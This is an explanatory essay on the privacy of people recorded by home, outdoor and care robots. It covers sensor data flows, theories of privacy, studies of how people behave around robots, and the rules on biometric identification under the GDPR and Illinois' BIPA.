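# Privacy and consent with robots that film, listen to and scan people

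## What do these robots record, and where does the data go?

Robots need to measure their surroundings to move through homes, shops and streets. The cameras, microphones and distance sensors they use also record people, which raises privacy questions about what the recordings contain, who receives them, what the recipients do with them, and whether the people recorded had any say. Some of these people bought the robot, while others are bystanders, which here means people who neither own nor control the robot recording them, such as guests, cleaners and passers-by.

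### The machines, and how common they are

DJI, a Chinese company better known for drones, sells a robot vacuum called the Romo. Tatar (2026), in *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*, described a flaw, since patched, that exposed live camera images, microphone sound and home maps from thousands of Romos. Other expensive vacuums probably handle similar data, while cheaper ones handle less. Babiloni (2026), in *Tu robot aspirador sabe algo más que aspirar*, reviewed the main brands' privacy policies and noted that only some models can take photographs and record video.

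Sony's robot dog, aibo, is a long-running example of a companion robot. Its 2019 version had a camera in its snout and used face recognition to remember family members, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. Home humanoids are meant for chores. Of those shown publicly, NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is the furthest along. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs US$20,000, and its promised tasks include laundry and dishwashers, according to The Conversation's *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* (2026).

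Outdoor robots include sidewalk delivery robots, such as the four-wheeled carts that Serve Robotics uses to deliver restaurant orders in American cities. Security robots patrol sites, and some companies use Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, for this as well as for inspecting industrial plants. A few robots scan a body to work on it. The American company Aescape built a massage table with two robotic arms, and sensors above the table measure the client's back in three dimensions before the arms start. The table needs this scan to give the massage, whereas a robot vacuum records people only incidentally.

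These types differ greatly in number. Makers shipped 7.885 million robot vacuums worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported by 박 (2026) in *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%*. Five companies (Roborock, Dreame, Ecovacs, Xiaomi and Mova) shipped 75% of them, so a few firms decide what most new vacuums do with their data. The newest annual figure for all consumer robots is almost 34.2 million sold in 2025, up 37%, from the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation, an industry body, surveyed 238 suppliers and did not scale the result up to the whole industry, so the figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total.

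The outdoor types are harder to count. The same release lists 117,500 transport and logistics robots for 2025, but that category includes robots that move goods inside buildings, so the figure doesn't show how many use pavements. The International Federation of Robotics counted 3,100 search, rescue and security robots sold in 2024. The Cleanzine (2025), a trade newsletter that carried the data, added that three in four were for security, or about 2,300.

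The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a small base, mostly outside the home. The research firm Counterpoint put shipments at more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, and HumanoidMegaHub, a trade news site, reports that theme parks, shops and other public venues drove most of the third quarter's growth. Very few humanoids are in homes. 1X took 10,000 orders for NEO in the five days after its launch in October 2025, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), which is roughly the number of robots the vacuum makers ship in three hours. In April 2026 the first robots off the line were going to 1X's own employees for testing at home, and heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for deliveries to private customers. It is unclear whether 1X has met that target. Contrary Research's *1X*, an undated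 investor's profile, describes the first consumer deployments as already under way, while a report from November 2026 still calls the robot "upcoming".

Forecasts about humanoid robots in the home also differ widely. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that they may go into homes first. The Conversation, citing the International Federation of Robotics, reports that useful and widely accepted home androids may be 20 years away.

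### The sensors, and why a robot needs them

A robot needs a camera to tell a sock from a cable, because distance measurements alone can't distinguish them. Some cameras are fixed in the body, while others turn on their own mount or with the robot's head to follow a hand or view a room from the doorway. According to 1X's specification, NEO has two 8.85-megapixel cameras that can deliver 90 images a second, with fisheye lenses that cover a very wide view. Software can also work out distance by comparing the pictures from two cameras, because a nearby cup shifts more between them than a distant wall does. Once the software has corrected for the lenses, the distance equals the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by that shift.

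A robot can pick up a command with one microphone, but with several it can also tell which direction the voice came from, because the sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different time. NEO has four microphones for beamforming, in which software delays and adds the signals to strengthen speech from one direction and weaken other sounds. The robot needs this to hear its owner over a running tap, but the same processing can also make a conversation across the room easier to hear.

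A depth camera produces an image in which every point holds a distance instead of a colour. Many depth cameras send out infrared light and either time its return or measure how a projected pattern of dots bends over a surface. A robot arm needs these distances to close on a handle, or to press on a person's back with the right force in the right place. An image of 1280 by 720 points holds 921,600 distances, so at 30 images a second the camera takes about 27.6 million readings a second.

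Software turns those readings into a point cloud, a set of measured points in space that together give the shape of a room, an object or a body. If the lens covers 90 degrees from side to side, neighbouring points on a surface two metres away are about 3 millimetres apart, so a head 15 centimetres wide gets about 48 readings across. Each reading may well be off by more than 3 millimetres, and glass or shiny metal can leave holes in the cloud. But software can combine a robot's many images into a better model than any single image gives.

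LiDAR measures distance with a laser, usually by timing how long a pulse of light takes to reach a surface and return. The round trip to a wall three metres away takes 20 billionths of a second. LiDAR works in the dark and generally has a longer range than a depth camera. Many robot vacuums have a small spinning unit that measures a single horizontal slice, which is enough for a floor plan. Larger units scan many slices at once, so a delivery robot with one captures the outline of everyone who walks by.

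Motion sensors measure the robot's own movement. Accelerometers and gyroscopes detect how it tilts and speeds up, and counters in the wheels or joints track how far it has moved. Without these sensors, a humanoid would fall over and a vacuum would lose its place on the map. They record much less about people, although they do register a shove or a hug.

A robot does not need its body to record most of this data. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, reported that 1X employees have been using detached NEO heads to control devices in their houses. A video from the company's chief designer shows one, a "factory defect", finding and playing a film on request. These heads are cast-off parts used by staff, not a product on sale. Still, each has cameras, microphones, speakers and an internet connection, so it can record much of what the whole robot can, though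 only from where it is placed.

### Three kinds of data

NEO's two cameras produce about 1.6 billion pixels a second at their full rate. At one byte per pixel, that is nearly 13 gigabits a second, well over ten times what a fast home connection carries, so software on the robot has to discard or compress most of the data before any of it leaves the robot.

These robots leave behind three kinds of data. A raw recording is the sensor's direct output, such as video, sound or a point cloud. Derived data is what software or a person makes from a recording, such as a floor map, the label "cup", a transcript or a biometric template. A biometric template is a short numerical summary of a face, voice or body that a recognition system computes and compares with others. Legal definitions of biometric data are narrower than the everyday sense and differ from place to place. Telemetry is the status and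 usage data that a robot automatically sends to its maker, such as battery level, error codes and hours of work.

According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the robot's service logs contain raw sensor data and details of how Spot interpreted it. The logs may also include images and sound unless the customer had the "Log Images" setting switched off at the time of recording. Switching it off later would not remove images and sound from existing logs. The notice lists performance metrics as a separate category.

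All three kinds of data can be personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A log of cleaning times contains no images of people, but it can show when a household is usually out, so it would be a mistake to rank the three kinds by how private they are. In her headline, Babiloni lists home, furniture and routines as the things a vacuum knows, and all of them are derived data or telemetry.

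### From the kitchen to the training set

Suppose a NEO, the home robot made by 1X, is unloading a dishwasher while its owner talks on the phone about a hospital appointment. A friend is sitting at the table, and a pharmacy bag with a name on it is on the counter. 1X has published enough about the robot to trace part of the path that the data it records would take.

Nearly everything is raw at the sensors. The friend's face and the printed name are pixels, and the phone call is sound. Telemetry also starts here, since the battery's electronics take a reading 100 times a second, according to 1X.

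The sensor data next goes to the robot's computer, where software finds the plates, labels the friend "person" so that the arm keeps clear, updates the map of the kitchen and perhaps turns speech into text in case somebody is giving an order. This is on-device processing: the robot's own computer analyses the data, rather than a company's servers. 1X describes NEO's chip as able to handle perception and decisions "without heavy cloud computing", which does not rule out some. DJI has gone further with one product. Wilmot (2026), in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*, reported a local data mode for the Romo 2, which keeps working offline. Once the software has produced its labels, the raw video may disappear from memory within a second or stay in storage, and nobody in the kitchen can tell which by looking.

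The data then crosses the home network. Status reports are tiny and lists of labels are small, but video is large enough that an owner who monitors the router's traffic could notice it, even when it is encrypted. Encryption at this stage protects the data from eavesdroppers but not, by itself, from the maker, whose servers usually hold the key. NEO's specification lists 5G as well as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, so the robot could also send data over the mobile network, bypassing the router. It is unclear from the specification whether the robot does this, or for what purpose.

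All three kinds of data may end up together on the maker's servers. After that, what happens to them depends on company policy, not on the robot's hardware. In Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?*, security researcher Brittany Postnikoff sorts the questions into collection, transit and storage. On storage, she asks who gets access and whether the data may be used to train AI models. For NEO, an obvious place to look is 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which the company updated the day before it launched the robot. The policy covers website visitors, orders and job applicants, but does not mention what the robot's cameras and microphones record.

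People may see a robot's data before it is stored. Fortune (2026) reported that for hard chores such as cleaning a bathroom, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over NEO's body and cameras. This remote operation requires live video, so an employee who takes over because the robot can't manage the dishwasher may also see a visiting friend and a pharmacy bag. Staff or contractors at a robot company may also go through stored images and draw boxes around cups and people by hand, which produces more derived data.

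The Conversation also reports that 1X records these remote sessions for future learning. The recordings are useful because they pair what the cameras captured with how a skilled human responded, which a learning system can imitate. They go into a training set, a collection of examples that software uses to adjust its behaviour. The friend's face is recorded too, although the robot doesn't need it to learn to unload a dishwasher. Deleting the clip later removes the raw recording but not what a model has already learned from it. According to Contrary Research, 1X regards the home as the best place to train general-purpose robots.

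Third parties can receive the data or handle it along the way, such as the firm that rents out the servers, a repair contractor, police with a warrant, or whoever buys the robot's maker. 1X's website policy allows disclosure to service providers, advertising partners, authorities and a future purchaser. Those terms cover names, payments and browsing, so it is unclear from them whether video from a kitchen would be shared as widely.

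European law assigns duties according to each party's role along this path. The controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The name on the robot's chest will often be the controller's, but responsibility can be unclear. In 2019 Postnikoff watched robots at Incheon airport in South Korea scan boarding passes and take travellers' photographs. Afterwards she identified two parties that might be responsible, the airport and the manufacturer LG, but found no privacy policy for the robots on either one's website.

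A controller must also practise data minimisation, which means collecting, using and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. To load a dishwasher, a robot needs to know where the plates and people are, and it may need to check the sound in the room for a command. If it overhears someone's phone call to a hospital during that check, keeping the recording afterwards is much harder to justify.

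## Why does it matter that the camera can move?

A home robot could change how it feels to be in a kitchen even if it stored only the positions of the plates. The book chapter *Robots and Privacy* (2012), by the American law professor Ryan Calo, sorts the effects of robots on privacy into direct surveillance, increased access and social meaning. The last doesn't depend on stored data.

Calo describes three privacy problems with robots. The most obvious is direct surveillance, since robots can go places and see things that people cannot, according to a summary of his chapter carried by the Lifeboat Foundation. The second is increased access, because a robot gives outsiders a way into the home. Researchers had already shown that an attacker could reach video and sound through several commercial robots, and governments can get into connected robots with the right legal process. The third is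 social meaning, because people react to robots that seem like company as though somebody were present. Such a robot can interrupt their solitude, and a record of what they say to it may be far more intimate than a record of how they use a washing machine. Calo thought that limits on police use and security rules for makers could reduce the first two problems, but that the third was harder to remedy.

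A camera that moves makes the first two problems worse. A stranger who breaks into a robot and can steer it may see every room, rather than the one room a fixed camera shows. Social meaning doesn't depend on movement. Calo's *They're watching. How can that be a good thing?* describes a demonstration house at Microsoft where a voice called Grace offers a recipe to anyone who puts flour on the counter. The voice would be less welcome to someone dancing in their underwear.

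### The argument from mobility

The case against the moving camera itself is narrower than Calo's. It has four steps:

1. People manage their privacy partly by knowing where others can see them.
2. A robot that moves and turns its camera removes that knowledge.
3. Removing it takes away a means of control, even if the robot stores nothing.
4. Nobody should take that means away without a good reason, so a mobile camera needs more justification than a fixed one.

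The first step mostly describes ordinary life. Kaminski (2019), in *Robots in the Home*, points out that people use walls to manage who can reach them at a given moment, and that they also rely on trusted friends not to repeat things and on people forgetting. Control seems to matter when the watcher is a device, too. In a survey of 825 Americans, *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* found that comfort with a range of care technologies depended on having options to control them. But the word "partly" is needed in step 1, because someone who loses track of the sight lines in a room can still rely on trust and good manners, as most people do with a guest.

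Movement matters partly because a moving camera can film areas hidden from a fixed one. Suppose a cupboard one metre wide stands two metres from a fixed camera. It hides a strip two metres wide at a distance of four metres from the camera, and a person can change clothes there unseen as long as nobody moves the camera or the cupboard. A robot with a camera can roll round the cupboard and film that strip.

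But step 2 is too strong as stated. Many security cameras also turn, and some sit behind dark domes that hide where they are pointing, whereas a robot is easy to notice. Calo argues that a machine with a face gives people "visceral notice": they don't need to read a privacy policy to realise that it can see them. On this view, a robot makes people more aware that they can be seen than a small camera on a bookshelf does.

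The notice is reliable only to the extent that the robot's body shows what its sensors can pick up. NEO's head can point away from someone whom its fisheye lenses still take in, a spinning LiDAR unit has no front, and microphones don't need to face anyone. The notice also comes late, because people learn that the robot can see them only when it comes through the door. A weaker version of step 2 survives these points. When a camera can move, people can't learn once where the safe spots are and rely on that, so they have to keep checking. A closed door restores some of that certainty if the robot is a vacuum, but not if it is a humanoid that can work the handle. This fits the finding of Windl and colleagues that concern rises with a robot's ability to move and handle things.

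### How people behaved around a camera and two robots

Caine, Šabanović and Carter tested part of this in *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors* (2012). They recruited 18 people aged 69 to 88 from a retirement community and randomly assigned six to each of three devices in a laboratory house. The devices were a camera mounted near the ceiling, a stationary low robot with a webcam on top, and the same robot following the participant while a researcher steered it remotely. Each participant named somebody who might one day care for them, imagined that this person was watching through the device, and then prepared a surprise party for that person. This gave participants a reason to hide what they were doing, which included phoning a guest, hanging a banner and putting on a birthday T-shirt.

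Four of the six people with the camera hid something, compared with one of six with each robot. Those who hid things covered the lens, turned their backs, moved the party to another room or spoke vaguely on the phone. The researchers had expected the most hiding around the mobile robot, because they thought its movements would remind people that somebody was watching.

With so few people, this is weak evidence. Caine and colleagues pooled the two robot groups and reported a p-value of 0.057, which they called significant although it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. That figure counts only outcomes in the direction opposite to their prediction. Counting both directions gives about 0.11, so a result this lopsided would turn up in roughly one experiment in nine even if the device made no difference. The comparison also doesn't isolate mobility, because the camera could pan, tilt and zoom,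 and it had a better view than the robots did from near the floor. The fairest test of mobility is therefore between the two robots, and the same number of people hid in both groups.

Few people hid from the robots. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) attributes this to unfamiliarity, but the interviews don't support that explanation. Participants had a reasonable idea of what the machines could do, and one said that the mobile robot seemed to be following them around. Four assumed that their caregiver wouldn't be watching then, and others never thought of hiding. People who didn't hide may have felt at ease, or they may have stopped keeping track of what the caregiver could see. The second explanation would support step 2, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

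Another result from the same study fits the argument less well. Participants rated how comfortable they would be doing various things at home, first without a device and later with the one they had met. Comfort with having sex with a partner fell by 5 points in the camera group and 4.67 in the stationary-robot group, but by only 0.5 in the mobile-robot group. Caine and colleagues suggest that people may have thought they could shoo the mobile robot out of the room. If so, mobility restores some of the control it takes away, at least for people the robot obeys, though bystanders usually have no authority to send it away.

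Newer studies show that the way a robot turns affects how people perceive it. In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022), many of the 23 participants found a robot kind or caring when it rotated its body, while some felt observed. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven report in *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) that people in a 2022 study by Yang and colleagues worried less about a robot observing them when it turned its back.

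Nilgar and his co-authors ran an experiment with 40 people and a robot that taught Japanese. While a second person sat nearby, the robot criticised each learner's pronunciation and handwriting. For half the learners, it spoke the criticism aloud. For the others, it looked around the room, turned its body and screen away from the second person, and showed the criticism silently. Learners rated the robot that turned away at 5.84 out of 7 for privacy awareness, against 3.36 for the one that spoke. However, the researchers assigned people to the groups alternately rather than at random, and the evidence that turning away reduced embarrassment was inconclusive.

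However, the robot had to sweep its camera across the room to find the second person, so the behavior that earned it a reputation for discretion also made it look at more of the room. The learners were judging how the robot passed on information about them, not what it recorded about anyone else, and people at home could easily confuse the two.

A lens cover is a more dependable sign that a robot isn't watching than a turned head. *Ask Before It Tells* (2026) describes a bedside robot that turns its head to the wall and retracts its lens behind an "eyelid" when someone holds up a palm, until a timer runs out. A covered lens can't film, regardless of what the software is doing, but a microphone can still pick up sound. Whether people understand the gesture is untested, and because of the timer, the person in bed has to remember when the robot will start watching again.

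### Being left alone, and acting unobserved

According to step 3, people lose something even if the robot stores nothing. Separating three meanings of "privacy" helps show what they lose. Informational privacy concerns who learns what about a person. Physical privacy is being left alone in a room. The third meaning is the freedom to act unobserved, for example to cry, practise a speech or sing badly without adjusting to an audience.

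A person can lose any one of these and keep the others. A hidden microphone collects information about someone who still feels alone. A robot with its sensors unplugged collects no information, but if it stands by the bed, it may still stop a person from feeling alone. Someone who wrongly believes a camera is on may stop singing.

Robots designed as companions put the most pressure on the second and third. Coggins (2022) compares time at home to an actor's time offstage, and argues that a social robot calls its users back onstage whenever it starts a conversation. Calo (2009), in *People Can Be So Fake*, goes further and predicts that machines that seem like people will keep their users in a state of constant arousal and make their attitudes and behaviour more conventional. He acknowledges that the size of the effect is disputed, although researchers broadly agree that human-like design produces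 reactions in controlled conditions.

The ratings that Caine and colleagues collected only partly fit this prediction. With a device in the house, participants expected to be less comfortable taking a shower or having friends over, but slightly more comfortable dancing, exercising and having an argument. The researchers suggest that people saw these last three activities as risky and thought they might need help. The increases were small and varied so much from person to person that they could be due to chance. Even so, being watched by someone who might call an ambulance is different from being watched by someone who might disapprove, and some people may prefer the first to being alone.

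That matters for step 4, the question of whether there is a good reason to take away people's knowledge of where they can be alone. A robot that can drive round the bed can find someone who has fallen behind it, and a fixed camera can't. Because the robot's ability to move makes it useful as well as removing the hiding place, the argument can't show that a moving camera is always wrong. It does show that the person who loses the hiding place must really benefit. A robot that patrols a bedroom to improve its floor map doesn't obviously meet that condition.

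### One fall, two recipients

For information that leaves the room, the most influential account of privacy is contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It defines privacy as personal information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it travels, called the transmission principle. Leaving any of them out makes the description ambiguous.

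Suppose a care robot finds an elderly woman on her bathroom floor and reports the fall to her daughter, and later to the woman's insurer.

| Parameter | Report to the daughter | Report to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman who fell | The woman who fell |
| Sender | The care robot | The care robot |
| Recipient | A relative who helps to look after her | A company that sets the price of her policy |
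| Type of information | A fall, with its time and place | The same fall |
| Terms | In confidence, so that the daughter can help | Under a data-sharing deal, for use in pricing |

The first report fits what families generally expect of one another. The second breaks the norms of care because, as the table shows, both the recipient and the terms have changed. A rule that only classed falls as "sensitive" or "not sensitive" would treat both reports alike.

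For Nissenbaum, a broken norm creates a presumption against the new flow of information, but the flow may still be justified, since some new flows are improvements. She next compares the interests of everyone affected, then considers ethical and political values such as fairness, and then the purposes of the setting. Here the insurer gains a more accurate price and the woman may pay more. It also seems unfair to charge her more because of a report she allowed only to get help. The purpose of care also counts against the flow. Nissenbaum notes that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them. The woman could likewise switch the robot off, which would leave it unable to report her next fall.

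An insurer is sometimes an appropriate recipient. If the woman claims for the cost of a broken hip, she will expect to tell the company how it happened. Sending a report to her daughter isn't always appropriate, though. FPF's *AgeTech Sector Report* (2026) found that caregivers like monitoring features more than the older adults they care for do, because the older adults experience them as surveillance. The woman might accept a report to her daughter only if she is still on the floor after ten minutes. In Nissenbaum's scheme, that condition is part of the terms on which information is shared.

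Nissenbaum also uses contextual integrity to answer a common defence of filming in public places, that any passer-by could have seen the same thing. She argues that a camera changes the situation because the people in front of it can no longer see who is seeing them. A robot with a face gives them back only part of that information. A visitor to a house with a NEO can see which way its head is pointing, but not whether a 1X employee is looking through its cameras.

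Nissenbaum's theory of information flows gives only limited support to the argument that a camera's mobility matters. According to Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, Nissenbaum wrote in 2010 that the right to privacy is neither a right to secrecy nor a right to control. If a robot deletes its images at once and sends nothing, there is no recipient to object to. The people in the room have then lost physical privacy or the freedom to act unobserved, which the theory isn't built to measure.

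### If no human ever looks

In *Schrödinger's Robot*, the legal scholar Ian Kerr asks whether machines that operate without human oversight can diminish privacy at all. The article's abstract, reproduced in *Should Robots Have Privacy?* (2018), mentions the American judge Richard Posner, who argued that a computer sifting through data doesn't invade anyone's privacy because it isn't sentient. By that reasoning, a robot that measures a bedroom and then deletes the measurements is like a thermostat, because it responds to the people in the room but nobody learns anything about them.

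A robot's camera can affect people even if nobody watches the footage. People who think somebody may be watching can change their behaviour, which Kaminski counts as a harm in itself. Software can also act on what it detects. An automatic report of a fall could raise the woman's insurance premium without any employee of the insurer reading it. And the people in the room usually have only the company's word that nobody looks.

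Posner's answer is convincing for informational privacy as long as the images really disappear and no decision depends on them, because it is then hard to say what anyone has learned or could use. But it doesn't address solitude or the freedom to act unobserved, which a robot with unplugged cameras could disturb as much as one with working cameras.

The opposite answer also has a problem. If the harm comes from feeling watched, then a secret camera that nobody checks does no harm, although many people would think it worse than an obvious one. To explain why, they would have to say that secret watching wrongs people even if they never find out, because it takes away their chance to decide how to behave in front of a camera. That is close to step 3 of the argument from mobility, and it means the wrong lies in the loss of control rather than in distress.

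### Phones and smart speakers

Most people who might worry about a robot already own a phone, and many also have a smart speaker. Homes have had microphones and cameras in these devices for years, so it is fair to ask what a robot adds.

A robot's ability to move may matter very little for sound. A smart speaker on the kitchen counter can pick up the same phone call about a hospital appointment as a NEO at the dishwasher. A phone also goes into the bedroom and the bathroom, and it holds messages, contacts and a location history that few robots could match. Anyone who is comfortable with these devices has no obvious reason to object to a robot's microphones.

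The objection is weaker for what the camera can see. Robots differ from laptops because they "proactively explore the physical world" (Calo, 2015, *Robot-Sized Gaps in Surveillance Law*). A phone goes where somebody carries it and spends much of the day in a pocket or flat on a table. People can tape over a laptop's camera and keep typing, but a humanoid needs its cameras for tasks such as finding the plates. One of 1X's detached NEO heads, placed on a shelf, is roughly a smart speaker with cameras, and a visitor can sit outside its view. When the head is on its body, the robot can move around the table to where it can see the visitor.

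A practice also isn't acceptable just because people have got used to it. Calo observes that tracking by loyalty cards and online cookies provokes little anger because it is hard to picture. Robots are easy to picture, and when the Seattle police announced plans to use two drones, the protests were so strong that the mayor grounded them. Calo thinks robots could therefore prompt a debate about surveillance that phones and computers should have started.

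Familiarity with a robot can also weaken people's legal position. In several areas of American privacy law, people who knowingly share information take the risk that it will be passed on. This applies to the phone numbers they dial, for example, because the phone company receives them too. Kaminski warns that a court could reason similarly about a robot's movement and find that owners who know their robot can enter any room have accepted that their home is no longer private. It would be harder to say this of a guest who had never seen the robot before.

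## What can a 3D scan, a voice recording or a way of moving reveal about a person?

Recognition software can link a face, a voice or a walk in one recording to the same person in another. If either recording is labelled with a name, the link identifies the person in both. A household robot's recording of a first-time guest could therefore be used to identify them, even if the robot doesn't have their name.

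### From a measurement to a match

Biometric recognition follows the same four steps for any part of the body. A sensor takes a measurement, such as a picture of a face or a few seconds of speech. Software reduces the measurement to a biometric template, often a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the software to produce similar lists from two recordings of one person and dissimilar lists from recordings of different people. The software then compares the new template with a stored one and scores their similarity. If the score reaches a threshold set by the operator, the software reports a match.

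Facebook once used such a system to suggest names for the people in photographs its users uploaded. Judge Nelson (2024) described the system in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The software found the faces in a photograph, then cropped, centred and scaled each one. It turned each crop into a string of numbers, which Facebook called a face signature, and compared that with the stored templates of users who had switched on face recognition and were connected to the uploader.

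A lower threshold makes the software more likely to mistake one person for another, which is called a false match, while a higher one makes it more likely to fail to recognise people it has on file. No setting removes both errors, because two pictures of the same woman in different light can differ more than a picture of her and a picture of her sister.

The same false match rate produces more false matches in a larger search, because the expected number is the rate multiplied by the number of people on file. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a search among 5 household members gives one false match in every 2,000 searches on average. A search among a million people gives about 100 false matches each time, even if the right person is on file.

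Errors also accumulate with repeated searches. A robot that runs 200 searches a day on visitors, each against those 5 templates, would mistake a visitor for a member of the household about once every ten days. In practice the errors would cluster, because the software would repeatedly misidentify a cousin who looks like the owner.

But a robot's maker rarely has to search a million people, because it usually knows the robot's address. If the address narrows the search to 500 people nearby, the expected number of false matches drops from 100 to 0.05. Facebook got a similar benefit by searching only the uploader's connections. An address can therefore make a mediocre recognition system better at identifying people than an excellent system without one.

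### Head, face, voice, walk and body

In the best-known test of head geometry, Schwarz and colleagues rebuilt the faces of 84 volunteers from MRI scans of their heads (*Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine, 2019). Face-recognition software then compared the rebuilt faces with ordinary photographs of the volunteers. It ranked the correct scan first for 70 of the 84 people (83%) and among the top five for 80 (95%). Guessing would put the correct scan first about once in 84 tries. MRI scans don't record skin or eye colour, so the shape of the head was enough to make these matches.

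A robot's depth camera would probably do worse than an MRI scan, which covers the head from every side and isn't blocked by hair. A depth camera measures the surface of the hair or hat. It also captures less detail from farther away. Readings that are 3 millimetres apart at two metres are only 0.8 millimetres apart at half a metre, which is roughly how close a robot would have to be to cut someone's hair. The study had only 84 people to search, so it can't show how often the method would pick the right person out of a city.

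A picture of a face is easier to exploit than a point cloud, mainly because so many named pictures already exist to compare it with. A biometric template identifies someone only when it is matched to another template with a name attached. Social networks and company websites link many faces to names, but few people have ever published a scan of their skull or a measurement of their walk. A home robot can link names to its own recordings. When the owner opens the door and says "Hello, Anna", the microphone picks up the visitor's name while the camera records her face.

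Voices differ because throats and mouths vary in size and shape, and because people have their own habits of pitch, rhythm and pronunciation. Software can turn these differences into a template called a voiceprint. A microphone can pick up speech in the dark and from the next room, so someone who has kept out of the camera's view may still be recognisable. Echoes, running taps and people talking over one another make recognition harder. NEO's beamforming microphones reduce some of that interference, and the cleaner sound would also make voices easier to recognise.

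The strongest evidence that movement can identify a person comes from virtual reality. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Nair et al., 2023) used recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. The recordings held only the positions and rotations of the headset and two hand controllers. Software trained on five minutes of play per person identified the right player 94% of the time from 100 seconds of movement, and 73% of the time from 10 seconds.

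Those conditions were favourable for identifying people because everybody was playing the same game, with trackers on their head and in their hands. A robot watching someone cook has neither advantage. The result applies more directly to the people who operate robots. A 1X employee who takes over a NEO wears a virtual-reality headset, so the movement data from the session could in principle identify the employee, even if someone blurred every face in the video.

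LiDAR seems to work better than a camera for recognising people by their walk outdoors. In *LidarGait*, Shen and colleagues (2023) recorded 1,050 people with both and found that recognition was more accurate from the LiDAR point clouds than from the outlines in the video. Their follow-up, *LidarGait++* (2025), makes more use of body size, which a point cloud preserves but a flat outline loses when someone walks away from the sensor. A delivery robot with one of the larger LiDAR units therefore collects the right kind of data to recognise a passer-by at night. A robot vacuum that scans a single slice near the floor captures little more than ankles.

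Body shape is a weaker identifier, at least on its own. The heights of adults of one sex have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so knowing somebody's height to the nearest centimetre narrows a crowd of a million people to roughly 35,000. Shoulder width and leg length narrow it further, but by less than one might expect, because tall people tend to have long legs. But in a household of five, height alone may be enough to tell everyone apart.

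### Health, age and emotion

A robot can also draw conclusions about people it can't name. Walking speed, for example, is one of the better-studied signs of health. *Gait Speed and Survival in Older Adults* (Studenski et al., 2011) pooled nine studies with 34,485 people aged 65 or over. Each additional 0.1 metres per second of walking speed was associated with about a 12% lower risk of death. A robot that can track someone between two doorways can measure their walking speed without medical equipment.

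That finding is reliable for groups, but much less so for the woman in the hallway, who may be walking slowly because she's carrying tea. Predictions about individuals are even less reliable when a condition is rare. Suppose software detects an illness from gait with 90% accuracy, both for people who have it and for people who don't, and that 20 of 1,000 people have it. The software will flag 18 of those 20, along with 98 healthy people, so only about one in six flags will be correct. That may be accurate enough to suggest a visit to the doctor, but it would be a poor basis for setting an insurance premium.

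Software can estimate age and sex from a face, but it makes errors. In the Facebook case, the plaintiff offered evidence that a face signature could predict both, and the court pointed out that the software had once matched him, a man, to a woman.

Claims about emotion are the weakest of these. Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the research and concluded that facial movements don't reliably show which emotion a person feels. People scowl when concentrating, and often don't scowl when angry. A robot can therefore detect a scowl correctly and wrongly conclude that the person is angry. If an employer or a relative believes that conclusion, it can hurt the person as much as a correct one would.

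### Why nobody can reissue a face

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), usually called BIPA, justifies having a special law partly on the grounds that people can change even a social security number after a breach, but not a biometric feature, which is unique to the body. Its findings say this leaves the victim with "no recourse". Because people use the same face everywhere, a leak of face data from a robot vacuum could make face recognition at a bank or an airport less safe for its owner.

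The finding slightly overstates the case, because a template, unlike a face, can be replaced. A company can discard its templates, change how it computes them and enrol everyone again, after which the stolen ones no longer work on its system. It can also check that a live person is in front of the camera. Neither step helps if the thief has the underlying measurement, since they can use a detailed point cloud or a clear voice recording to make a new template for any system.

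A stolen template may also reveal more than its owner expects, because a face can sometimes be rebuilt from it. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai and colleagues (2018) rebuilt faces well enough that recognition software often accepted them as the original person. Facebook's product manager told the court that nobody could work backwards from a face signature to the face, and that may well be true of Facebook's system.

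### When a head scan becomes biometric data

Under Article 4(14) of the EU's GDPR, personal data are biometric if they result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

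Suppose a robot builds a precise model of a customer's head to guide a pair of scissors. The MRI study suggests that such a model could identify the customer, so it may well meet the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14). But as long as the robot uses the model only to steer the scissors, Article 9's prohibition on biometric identification doesn't apply. The GDPR's ordinary duties still apply, and Article 9 may apply for a different reason if the model reveals something about the customer's health.

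BIPA instead lists what it covers: fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand geometry and face geometry. It also covers information based on any of these that is used to identify a person. It excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height and weight.

| What the robot holds | Biometric data under the GDPR? | Covered by BIPA? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or video of a face | Not by itself | No, the Act excludes photographs |
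| Face template | Yes, if it allows identification | Yes, if it can identify someone |
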